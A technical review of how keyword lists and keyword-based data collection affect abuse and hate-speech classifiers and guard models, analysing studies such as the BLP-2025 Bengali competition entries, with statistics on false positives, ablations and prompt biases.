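Words that appear in both abusive and harmless writing would cause less trouble if training data contained enough harmless uses of each. Abuse is rare, so random samples of posts contain very little of it, and many researchers have instead collected posts by searching for slurs and swear words. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) examines how this affected classifiers before prompted language models became common.

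Yin and Zubiaga compared three sets of English tweets: AbuseEval, a 2017 dataset by Davidson and colleagues, and one by Founta and colleagues. Davidson's team searched for terms in the Hatebase dictionary. Founta's team drew a random sample, then used slurs, swear words and negative sentiment to increase the share of abuse. AbuseEval came mostly from searches for less loaded phrases, such as "you are" and "gun control". Yin and Zubiaga checked every post against 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. The percentages and the last column below are calculated from their counts. "Harmless" means neither abusive nor offensive.

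| Dataset | Posts | Posts with a listed word | Harmless, among posts with one | Harmless, among posts without one | Chi-square / posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 14,100 | 15% | 28% | 74% | 0.13 |
| Davidson | 24,783 | 99% | 16% | 78% | 0.02 |
| Founta | 99,996 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 0.57 |

The last column shows how strongly the labels are linked to the presence of a listed word, where 1 is again a perfect match. A model could do well on the Founta data by checking for little more than listed words, but that check is almost useless on the Davidson data, because 96% of the harmless posts there also contain one.

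Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, a language model from 2018, separately on the Founta, AbuseEval and Davidson datasets and tested each version on all three. The model trained and tested on Founta wrongly flagged harmless posts with listed words most often, followed by the one trained and tested on AbuseEval. The Davidson model made this mistake much less often, even though its data came from the most direct keyword search. The mistakes came from the link between listed words and abusive labels in the training data. Davidson's annotators had detailed definitions and an instruction not to judge words in isolation, while Founta's began with very brief definitions.

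Searching by keyword also yielded few abusive posts without a listed word. The Davidson data has only 49 abusive or offensive posts of this kind, so a model has little chance to learn what they look like. All three models missed abuse without keywords more often than they flagged harmless keyword use. They also did worse on unfamiliar data, with macro-F1 between 0.63 and 0.75 on the dataset a model was trained on and between 0.47 and 0.63 on the others. The datasets differ in size and definitions as well as in keywords, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. Still, the results suggest that developers should collect harmless uses of a word as deliberately as abusive ones, especially for communities where people often reclaim slurs.

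Later studies found a similar reliance on surface wording in guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guard models with older filters on sentences from the web. The guard models' labels partly matched those produced by a list of sexual terms. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.25, and MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored about 0.50. Some agreement is reasonable, since sexual content contains sexual words. The guard models' labels matched those produced by a list of slurs only weakly.

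Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, on contrasting sentences in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating harmful from harmless sentences. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

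A model that is less sensitive to particular words can still miss abuse. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), the small model OLMo-2-7B, which raised few false alarms, did not flag "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", a sentence with no slur or swear word. Two other small models flagged it.

### Whose harmless writing gets flagged?

False positives affect some groups more than others, and the longest-documented case is African American English. Sabadin and colleagues cite 2019 research in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive. Annotators were part of the cause, since they became less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that ToxicBERT still gave text in African American English toxicity scores averaging 1.8 times those for standard American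 English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. A harmless post becomes a false positive only if its score crosses the platform's threshold, but a single threshold for everyone will catch more of this group's harmless posts.

People also get flagged for writing about certain groups, whether or not they are members. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They over-flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, although OpenAI's and Amazon's did somewhat better than the rest.

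Stranisci and colleagues found related differences in the three guard models.

| Guard model | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Mentions of men flagged | Mentions of women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary writing, because every sentence had already triggered at least one older filter. They also describe the people mentioned in the sentences, who may not have written them. In a separate set of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the guard models flagged. But they were deciding what should stay in a model's training data, which is a more permissive standard than what a platform should publish, and the researchers had deliberately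 included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

The same groups can also get too little protection. The commercial services missed hate speech expressed without obvious keywords, especially when it targeted LGBTQ+ people. Raising the threshold for flagging a post would spare more of these groups' harmless posts but let through more of the abuse aimed at them. Reducing both errors requires a better way to tell abusive posts from harmless ones, which topic words such as "woman" or "Muslim" can't provide.

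## Do keyword lists improve detection?

The best-documented comparisons of a classifier with and without a bare keyword list come from two teams in the same Bengali competition. Both reported that the list helped, one by 2.3 percentage points and the other by 2.8. The first gain amounts to four comments. The second is much too large to be explained by which comments happened to be in the test set, but it may come from how the team trained or tested its model. Researchers have mostly tested newer models without a list, and those models can already interpret much of the slang a list would contain.

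### The competition and its baselines

*Overview of BLP-2025 Task 1* (Hasan, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35 undergraduates, all native Bengali speakers, labelled the comments for this competition. Three of them judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. The final test used 10,200 comments.

| Category | Test comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmless) | 5,751 | 56.4% |
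| Abusive | 2,312 | 22.7% |
| Political hate | 1,220 | 12.0% |
| Profane | 709 | 7.0% |
| Religious hate | 179 | 1.8% |
| Sexism | 29 | 0.3% |

The annotators' agreement on these categories was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they used each category about as often as it appears in the final labels, two annotators would agree by chance on 39% of comments, and a score of 0.71 means they agreed on about 82%. So when a classifier's output differs from the official label, it sometimes matches the label one of the annotators chose.

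The winning team scored 73.62 on micro-F1, which here equals accuracy. A program that always answers "none" scored 56.38. The organisers also trained a simple program that looks at the individual words in a comment but ignores their order. *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1* (Saha, Asib and Hoque, 2025), the paper on another team's entry, reports that this program scored 60.20. It could learn a weight for each of 5,000 words from 35,522 labelled comments, yet it beat the program that always answers "none" by less than four points. A keyword list gives a language model a small part of the same information, without the weights. Most of the winner's lead over the program that always answers "none" must come from how the words fit together.

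### How PromptGuard uses its list

PromptGuard, Hossan and Roy Dipta's competition entry, gives Qwen3-32B labelled examples and keyword lists, with a warning that the keywords are only hints. The model had no further training on the competition's data. The prompt instructs it to compare the comment with the examples, consider its tone and context, and check whether any listed words are "present and relevant". The model then sets out the evidence for and against each category before choosing one. The program takes a majority vote over several answers, starting with three prompts that use 360 different examples in total. If all three answers differ, it runs extra rounds with randomly chosen examples. If the vote is still tied after about ten extra rounds, it picks at random among the categories with the most votes.

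Voting across prompts can reduce the damage from an unlucky set of examples. It helps much less with a misleading keyword, because every prompt contains the same lists.

PromptGuard scored 67.61 and came 30th of 36 teams. Most of the other teams had fine-tuned their models, which means training them further on the competition's labelled comments. PromptGuard beat the words-only program by about seven points without fine-tuning, though its keywords did draw on labelled data. But the score measures the whole system, including the model, the examples and the voting. To find out what the list contributed, Hossan and Roy Dipta ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the change.

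### Four more correct comments

The comparison used a sample of 174 comments, 29 from each category, because rerunning the full test would have taken hours of computing. The prompt without keywords classified 100 comments correctly (57.47%), and the prompt with keywords classified 104 correctly (59.77%).

The usual way to judge such a difference is the exact McNemar test, which compares two systems on the same items. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to suicidal thoughts, uses this test to check whether an intervention changes how often the models refuse.

 

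The test ignores the comments that both versions got right or both got wrong, since those can't show which version is better. Call the number that only the version with the list got right b, and the number that only the version without it got right c. If the list made no difference, each of these b + c comments would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the real one. When b is larger than c, the formula is:

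p = 2 × P(at most c heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin)

Hossan and Roy Dipta report only the totals, so we know that b − c = 4 but not b or c. The table shows the p-value for several possible values of b and c.

| Right only with the list (b) | Right only without it (c) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 18 | 0.64 |

The lowest possible p-value is 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the list had corrected the classification of four comments and introduced no errors, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. To get below 0.05, the list would have had to correct at least six and introduce no errors.

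The result doesn't show that the list is useless either, because a sample of 174 comments is too small to tell a useful list from a slightly harmful one. If b was 12 and c was 8, a rough 95% interval for the list's effect would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7.

Other results on the same sample put the four comments in perspective. Replacing Qwen3-32B with the smaller Qwen3-14B, while keeping the list, reduced the number of correctly classified comments by 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b classified one more comment correctly than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Three examples per category also worked better than the 20 that PromptGuard used. Hossan and Roy Dipta attribute this to long prompts distracting the model. They tested the list only with 20 examples, so its effect in the shorter prompt is unknown.

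Harmless comments also make up only 17% of this sample (29 of 174), compared with 56% of the full test, and many of the errors a keyword list introduces are likely to be on harmless comments. The published net gain of four correct answers is consistent with a list that fixed seven errors on the 145 harmful comments and introduced three on the 29 harmless ones. In that case, accuracy would have risen by 4.8 points on harmful comments and fallen by 10.3 on harmless ones. With the full test's mix of harmful and harmless comments, and the same gain in every harmful category, overall accuracy would fall by almost four points.

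The two prompts also differ in more than the keywords, because removing the list removed the warning above it and the instruction to check for listed words. That instruction might make the model attend more closely to the comment, whatever words are listed. Hossan and Roy Dipta could have separated the two effects by testing a list of randomly chosen words with the same warning and instruction, but they did not.

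Hossan and Roy Dipta write in their paper's summary that PromptGuard outperformed random approaches, which scored 14.65. That is the organisers' score for a program that guesses one of the six categories at random, which should be right about one time in six. The summary could give the impression that the score came from a test of random keywords, because it also mentions exploring statistical keyword selection "versus random approaches". The 14.65 is from the competition's development phase. On the final test, random guessing scored 16.38.

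The summary also describes the keywords as having the most consistent impact "across all categories". The ablation gives only one overall score for each prompt, so it can't support this claim. With 29 comments per category, category scores would have been very unreliable anyway.

### Which mistakes did PromptGuard make?

This table shows PromptGuard's errors on the full test in more detail. Each row shows how PromptGuard classified the comments that have a particular official label, with correct answers in bold.

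| Official label | Abusive | None | Political | Profane | Religious | Sexism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | **471** | 1,093 | 521 | 57 | 120 | 50 |
| None | 106 | **5,023** | 443 | 26 | 111 | 42 |
| Political hate | 39 | 241 | **893** | 22 | 23 | 2 |
| Profane | 81 | 128 | 99 | **374** | 20 | 7 |
| Religious hate | 3 | 37 | 5 | 1 | **133** | 0 |
| Sexism | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **18** |

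With the five harmful categories combined, PromptGuard labelled 34% of harmful comments as harmless (1,510 of 4,449) and 13% of harmless comments as harmful (728 of 5,751). False negatives outnumbered false positives by about two to one, even though the test contained more harmless comments than harmful ones. Hossan and Roy Dipta also note that the model leans towards "none".

The false positives are concentrated in the categories whose lists consist mainly of topic words. PromptGuard flagged 728 harmless comments and labelled 596 of them political hate, religious hate or sexism. It also used these three labels too often overall, assigning political hate to 1,961 comments instead of 1,220, religious hate to 407 instead of 179, and sexism to 119 instead of 29. But it used "abusive" and "profane" too rarely.

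We would expect this if words such as "vote" and "Muslim" led the model to label harmless comments as hate, but other parts of the prompt could also be the cause. The category names mention politics and religion, so a model might choose "political hate" for any angry comment about politics even without a list. Each prompt also contains as many examples of sexism as of harmless comments, which could make the rare categories look much more common than they are. The 174-comment ablation can't replace a full test without the list, which would show how many of these errors remain.

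### Why did PromptGuard miss so much abuse?

PromptGuard did worst on the "abusive" category, where it found only 471 of 2,312 comments (20% recall). Hossan and Roy Dipta suggest semantic overlap as one possible reason. Six of the nine words on the abusive list, including "mad", "shame" and "TV", can also appear in harmless comments. They did not test this explanation, for instance by comparing the model's errors on comments with and without those words.

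The errors count against the simplest version of their explanation, which is that "mad" and "shame" led PromptGuard to label harmless comments abusive. It made that mistake on only 106 comments, or 1.8% of all harmless ones. Its "abusive" answers were right 67% of the time, a higher precision than for political hate, religious hate or sexism.

Overlap could still contribute indirectly. A model that has learned that "mad" is often harmless may give the hint little weight, so the list would neither help nor cause false positives. But Ecstasy, the entry by Hasan, Musarrat and Adnan, suggests this is probably not the main cause. Its top five abusive keywords are all on PromptGuard's list too, yet it detected 53% of the abusive comments in the competition's validation set, more than twice PromptGuard's share. The two teams used different models and test comments, and Ecstasy also learned from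 8,212 labelled abusive comments, while each PromptGuard prompt contained only 20.

Training probably helps so much because the boundary of the category is hard to guess. PromptGuard's prompt names the category "abusive" without defining it, and the dataset's labels might surprise a newcomer. For example, annotators treated the comment "Your politics is ridiculous" (translated) as an attack on an organisation, though many platforms would leave it up. The boundary between abuse and political hate is also unclear, since insulting a politician can be either. PromptGuard misclassified 521 abusive comments as political hate, 28% of its errors on the abusive category.

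Fine-tuned models also have trouble separating "abusive" from "none". Saha and colleagues combined three such models, with no keyword list, and came ninth. Their system often confused the two labels. It missed "What did the devil's aunt say?" and a comment telling someone not to become an actor because "everyone will demand children from you". A keyword list offers no useful hint about either comment. Neither contains any of PromptGuard's nine abusive keywords, and the second uses "child", which is on the profane list, in its ordinary sense.

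Both comments also contain no swear words. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues tested several language models on hateful and harmless text, each with and without profanity. The models did worse on hateful text without profanity and on harmless text with it, so they seem to rely too much on swearing as a sign of hate. The Bengali dataset puts profanity in its own category, so a large share of the insults labelled "abusive" probably contain no swear words. A model that relies too much on swearing would label many of them harmless.

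Confusion between abuse and profanity explains much less. PromptGuard labelled only 57 abusive comments as profane and 81 profane comments as abusive. Annotator disagreement must account for some of the errors, but two annotators agreed on roughly four comments in five, and PromptGuard found only one abusive comment in five. Disagreement can't explain most of that gap unless it was far worse for abuse than for the other categories. An unclear boundary, very few examples and the absence of swear words fit the evidence better than confusion with profanity, annotator disagreement or harmless uses of the listed words.

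### Keywords in a fine-tuned model

Ecstasy came fifth with a score of 73.28, about a third of a point behind the winner. Hasan, Musarrat and Adnan added keywords to each category's description in the prompt, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on these prompts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They also tested the system with different parts removed, using 2,512 validation comments.

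| Version | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 73.2 |
| Without stop-word removal | 71.6 |
| Without TF-IDF filtering | 71.1 |
| Without keywords in the prompts | 70.4 |
| Original Llama model, without fine-tuning | 42.3 |

The keywords appear to add 2.8 points, or about 70 comments. A net gain of 70 would be non-significant on a McNemar test only if the two versions differed on roughly half of all the comments, which is very unlikely for two systems this similar. The difference is therefore almost certainly real, but it is less clear that the listed words caused it.

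The paper doesn't report whether the team retrained the model after removing the keywords. If they removed the keywords only for the test, the model's score could fall just because the prompt differed from those used in training. If they retrained the model, the comparison is fairer, but two training runs can differ by chance even with identical prompts. The McNemar test accounts only for chance in the choice of test comments, so repeated training runs would be needed to rule out chance differences between runs.

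A fine-tuned model may also benefit little from the list, because the keywords came from the team's own training comments and the prompt contained the same words for every comment. The model could already learn from the training comments that "mosque" is common in religious hate. A list might still help with rare categories, which have few training examples, but Ecstasy detected only 18% of the sexist comments and 22% of the religious hate.

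The version without TF-IDF filtering is the best evidence that the choice of words matters. It scored only 0.7 points higher than the version with no keywords. If it still had keyword lists, but with less carefully chosen words, then most of the gain disappeared when the words got worse, and the result is close to the random-word comparison that PromptGuard lacks. But Hasan, Musarrat and Adnan don't describe what replaced the filtered words, so the evidence is only suggestive.

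They also describe some drawbacks of relying on keywords. The model often missed comments that mixed Bengali with English or wrote Bengali words in Latin letters, which they attribute to a keyword list mostly in Bengali script. The model also had trouble with sarcasm and indirect hate because it depended heavily on surface signs. They don't report whether the version without keywords made fewer of these mistakes, so the list may not be responsible.

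### Other languages and newer models

Outside this competition, researchers have more often tested other additions to a prompt. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) used 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Adding a two-sentence description of the video raised recall by 0.12 on average and F1 by up to 0.10. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, missed 331 fewer toxic comments with the description. The description could also lower precision, since the highest score, 0.94, came from GPT-4.1 without it. Unlike a keyword list, which is the same for every comment, a description gives the model information about the particular comment it is classifying, such as whom the commenters are talking about.

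The effect of adding something to a prompt can also vary greatly between models. *The Brittle Compass* (2026) removed parts of a prompt for classifying Slovak media discourse about migration. Removing the examples lowered the macro-F1 of Llama 4 Maverick from 0.77 to 0.70, while that of Llama 4 Scout, released alongside it, stayed at about 0.96. Removing the task description lowered Scout's score by 0.10 and Maverick's by only 0.02. Even if PromptGuard's keyword list did help Qwen3-32B, it might have no effect on another model, or make it worse.

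A list of swear words and insults seems particularly unlikely to help a capable model. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, flagged harmless comments from three English datasets when asked a yes-or-no question with no keyword list in the prompt.

| Dataset | Flagged, with an offensive term | Flagged, without one |
|---|---|---|
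| IsHate | 73% | 8% |
| SBIC | 36% | 7% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% |

Some of the gap may reflect borderline comments whose "harmless" label is debatable. Still, GPT-4o could detect offensive words without a list. The researchers also found that the smaller GPT-4o mini identified such words better than a profanity-matching tool or the Hatebase dictionary. Adding these words to the prompt would give the model little new information, and might increase its already strong tendency to flag harmless comments.

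The case for a list is stronger with slang, because its meaning can be obscure and can change quickly. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on tweets that might refer to opioids. Stronger models have appeared since, but these four are much more capable than the ones in the Bengali experiments. The prompt described each model as knowledgeable about online slang but included no list of terms.

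One test used all 492 tweets containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, from a month's sample. Only 6.7% were about opioids, so a filter that flagged them all had an F1 of 0.126. The language models scored between 0.824 and 0.972. For "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow, the best filter scored 0.009 and the models scored between 0.540 and 0.862. The models also did better than six published dictionaries on tweets not selected by keyword, with F1 scores of 0.544 to 0.769 compared with 0.080 to 0.540.

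These results compare language models with filters, so they don't measure what a list would add to a model's prompt. But a model that already scores 0.97 on "fenty" has almost nothing to gain from being told that the word can mean fentanyl. There is more room for improvement on "smack", although the official labels are uncertain. One researcher assigned them, and their agreement with a second researcher was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

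Keyword lists have the most room to improve detection when the model has never seen the slang. Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 harmless ones, and replaced the ambiguous word in each with the name of a Pokémon, so the models had to rely on the rest of the tweet. On average, the models wrongly flagged about one of the harmless tweets but missed about 33 of the 80 about opioids. A list of the new code words would have given the models the information they lacked, but it could also have produced false positives, because the harmless tweets contained the same names.

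Nobody in the study tried this, and it would be a much better test of a keyword list than adding common words such as "mad" or "vote". *Explain the Flag* (2026) combines a vocabulary of hateful terms with a language model, but the vocabulary includes each term's meaning, which gives the model considerably more information than a bare list.

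## How does a listed word change the model's decision?

A language model processes the word "liar" in a comment whether or not a list mentions it, and it has already learned what the word means. If listing "liar" changes the verdict, the list must be adding something else. It might supply a meaning the model hasn't learned, show how a particular dataset classifies comments, or give the word more weight. The first two can help the model tell abusive comments from harmless ones, but the third may only make it flag more of both.

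### What a list can add

A model is most likely to lack the meaning of new slang, coded terms and words from languages that make up little of its training text. The opioid tweets rewritten with the names of Pokémon were an extreme case, and a list of the new code words would have supplied the missing meanings. Listing "liar" doesn't help in this way because the model already has the word's meaning from training.

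For other words, the meaning is clear but the correct label isn't. Any model can translate the Bengali word for "thief", but the translation doesn't show whether the competition's annotators labeled "the minister is a thief" as abuse or political hate. A keyword list can reveal some of their labeling conventions. This raises the score on that dataset, but it may be useless or misleading on a platform that defines the categories differently.

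A list can make the model treat a listed word as stronger evidence of abuse. Suppose a model without a list puts the probability of abuse at 40% for "Typical liar, as usual" and 30% for "He called me a liar in front of everyone". It flags anything above 50%, so it flags neither. If listing "liar" triples the model's odds of abuse for each message, the probabilities rise to 67% and 56% and the model flags both, though the insult still ranks above the complaint.

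Listing a word effectively lowers the threshold for comments that contain it. It also raises those comments relative to comments without the word, which is an improvement only if the model was giving the word too little weight. With offensive words, it seems more likely that the model was giving them too much, since GPT-4o was too likely to flag harmless comments containing one even without a list. Models can also give too much weight to topic words. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a neutral meme that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, labelled hateful, apparently because its text mentioned a religious group.

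### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made under uncertainty, gives a way to separate these effects. Discrimination is how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless texts, and the threshold is how much evidence it needs before it flags one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. If H is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags and F is the share of harmless texts that it flags, then:

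discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.75) is 0.67. A d′ of zero means the classifier flags harmful and harmless texts at the same rate. A higher c means it has a higher threshold for flagging any text.

This invented example has 1,000 comments, 100 of them abusive.

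| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments flagged, of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Harmless comments flagged, of 900 | 45 | 99 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 77.5% | 82% |
| Precision on the real mix | 57% | 43% |
| F1 on the real mix | 0.585 | 0.547 |

The list has lowered the model's threshold for flagging a comment without changing how well it distinguishes abusive comments from harmless ones. On a balanced test, with 100 comments of each kind, the classifier catches 15 more abusive comments and wrongly flags 6 more harmless ones, so accuracy goes up. On the real mix, it catches the same 15 but wrongly flags 54 more, and F1 goes down. A developer who saw only the balanced test would conclude that the list had made the model better at distinguishing the two. PromptGuard's ablation would favour a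 lower threshold even more strongly, because it has five harmful comments for every harmless one.

The mix of comments matters just as much with real models. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia comments, 11% of which were toxic. Its F1 was 44 on the full data and 86 on a balanced selection from it, with the same prompt. Recall was 98% both times, but precision was only 28% on the full data, compared with 76% on the balanced selection.

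A lower threshold can help. If people review every flagged comment, catching 15 more abusive comments may justify 54 extra checks. Whether it helps also depends on how readily the model flags comments to begin with. Dong and colleagues studied a different decision, whether a model should act (for instance by calling a software tool), and found two small models with almost identical balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time. The researchers then adjusted copies of several models to make them more likely to act, and trained each original to imitate its adjusted copy. Accuracy rose in models that had acted too rarely and fell in those that had acted too often. A list that makes a model more likely to flag comments could likewise help one classifier and harm another.

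*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) suggests that different additions to a prompt affect different parts of the decision. In its experiment, small open models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In one test, the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. The higher figure moved the threshold towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer with either figure. Discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

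Five of the six models trained as assistants also overreacted to the stated percentage. Raising it from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal judge would multiply the odds in its answers by 16 too. On a logarithmic scale, these five models moved 1.3 to 3.9 times as far. They gave more extreme probabilities in general, so the percentage wasn't the only thing they overweighted. But a model may well overreact in the same way to a list of "words often found in abusive comments".

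Labelled examples had a different effect. Sixteen of them reliably improved models' ability to tell AI writing from human writing in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, while two examples hardly helped. Laubrock's explanation is that examples show a model which features go with which label in the material at hand. A keyword list does the same when it reveals how the cases in a dataset are labelled, but what the model learns may not apply to other material. Simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on the models' internal activity for newspaper texts tended to reverse the labels on chat messages, because some features that marked AI writing in the newspapers marked human writing in the chats.

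### How much do swear words already count?

Ye and colleagues studied how much swearing affects models' decisions when the prompt contains no keyword list. They divided HateCheck's English test sentences into four groups, by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. They tested four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 14B, and Gemma 3 12B), as well as Perspective API and the guard model Llama Guard 3. The prompt asked for a label and gave no definition of hate speech.

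The researchers then made three kinds of edit:

- **Mask:** they replaced a swear word with a blank marker, so that "The fucking train is late again" lost its profanity but kept its structure.
- **Tag:** they replaced the swear word with a marker showing that some profanity had stood there.
- **Insert:** they added a general swear word, aimed at nobody, to the end of a sentence that had none.

Masking the swear word sharply raised accuracy on harmless sentences, often to nearly 100%, so the word alone had been causing many of the false positives. Inserting a swear word into harmless sentences caused large drops in accuracy, but inserting one had little effect on how the language models classified hateful sentences, which they mostly identified from the rest of the wording.

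Masking lowered every system's accuracy on hateful sentences with profanity, and Perspective API's fell the most. Tagging lowered accuracy much less, so the models seem to respond more to the presence of profanity than to the particular word. The drop from masking is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because some of these sentences contain slurs, and masking a slur can remove the hateful part of the sentence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some masked sentences may no longer be hateful.

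The paper's table for sorting the sentences appears to contain a printing error. HateCheck marks hateful test types with "h" and harmless ones with "nh". The table assigns harmless profanity to the "hateful with profanity" group, and hateful slurs and profanity to the "harmless without profanity" group. The filters for three of the four groups have evidently switched rows. The examples and results make sense only with the filters in the correct rows, so the error probably affects the table and not the experiment.

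Inserted swear words did more damage in the larger models, with 12 or 14 billion parameters, than in those with 8 billion. Asking for reasoning before the answer tended to help the larger models and often made the smaller ones worse. The reasoning prompt may be partly responsible, because it first told the model to check for profanity or offensive language, which is close to telling it to check for listed words. On harmless swearing in a second dataset, REACT, accuracy with this prompt fell from 92% to 83% for Llama 3.1 and from 88% to 78% for Qwen3 8B, but rose from 83% to 89% for Gemma. The test can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of being told to look for swearing.

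Llama Guard 3 did best on HateCheck's harmless swearing, and Ye and colleagues describe it as the steadiest system throughout. But when they tagged the profanity in hateful sentences, it had the second-largest drop of the ten set-ups, judging by the order of the bars in their chart. It also tied for last on REACT's harmless swearing among the models answering without examples or reasoning. A high threshold for flagging text could explain some of its steadiness on harmless text. In *Safety-Flag*'s broader tests, it wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless items but missed 35% of harmful ones.

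The REACT researchers also added labelled examples to the prompt. The table gives accuracy without and then with them, averaged over five sets of texts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans.

| Model | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 84% | 81% → 95% | 98% → 95% | 92% → 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% → 85% | 80% → 95% | 98% → 95% | 88% → 72% |
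| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 80% | 90% → 95% | 97% → 98% | 77% → 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% → 79% | 96% → 99% | 97% → 99% | 83% → 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% → 67% | 80% → 84% | 97% → 97% | 77% → 71% |

Qwen3 8B caught more hate of both kinds but also wrongly flagged more harmless text of both kinds, as we would expect from a lower threshold. On texts with profanity, its threshold (c) fell by about 0.7, while its discrimination (d′) rose by only about 0.2. Qwen3 14B, however, improved in all four columns, so the examples did improve its discrimination.

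These experiments changed the words in the text but put no keywords in the prompt's instructions, so they don't measure the effect of a keyword list. But these models already gave swear words too much weight, so listing those words in the prompt would most likely cause more false positives on harmless swearing. The experiments provide weaker evidence about topic words such as "mosque", or about slang that a model has never seen.

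Newer models probably handle these particular sentences better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four recent models reached a balanced accuracy of 95% to 97% on HateCheck, although the test has been public since 2021 and may be in their training data. Some of the remaining errors were unrelated to swearing. One model, Hy4, missed 32 hateful statements about women, including "Women are just so sickening."

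### Do words in the prompt bias the label?

Research on few-shot prompting is more relevant here because it changes what surrounds the text. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) gave a model random words to classify instead of a sentence. When the words came from a hate-speech dataset, the model assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95. Vocabulary alone was enough to produce the label, since a random string of words makes no statement about anyone. However, these words took the place of the comment, and a model may treat words in a separate, labelled list differently.

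*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) tested the effect of words inside the labelled examples in a prompt. If a "trigger" word appeared alongside one label, models used it as a shortcut when they classified new texts, sometimes after a single example. Larger models did this more than smaller ones. Triggers near the end of the prompt also had more influence, which matters for keyword lists because they usually come just before the comment. The models tested predate the current generation, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

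A shortcut that a model learns from a prompt can extend to words that aren't in the prompt. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes models that were given city names paired with negative emotions and then predicted negative emotions for a new city. Similarly, a list containing "mosque", "mullah" and "Islam" might make a model more likely to label text as abusive when it contains "imam" or "Ramadan", which aren't on the list. If so, removing one misleading entry would solve only part of the problem.

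The labels in a prompt can also distort a model's answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models prompts in which every example had the same label, and accuracy fell to 12% or less. The models answered as if the labels they had seen were the only ones available. PromptGuard's keyword lists have a milder imbalance, since they cover the five harmful categories but give no words for "none". PromptGuard's balanced examples may have made up for this.

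A keyword list, unlike a labelled example, gives the model no correct answer to imitate. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested something similar in a study of shopping decisions. The prompt began with eight other product choices, some framed as being about pleasure and some about usefulness, with no answers given. Changing the mix shifted how models treated the next choice, and context had the largest effects when the decision was ambiguous. If moderation works the same way, a keyword list will matter most for borderline comments, where a harmless use of a listed word is also easiest to misread.

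The best recent evidence from moderation itself also concerns examples. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. It compared prompts containing the platform's detailed policy with prompts containing ten typical moderated posts for each label and ten safe posts. The table shows the results for Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

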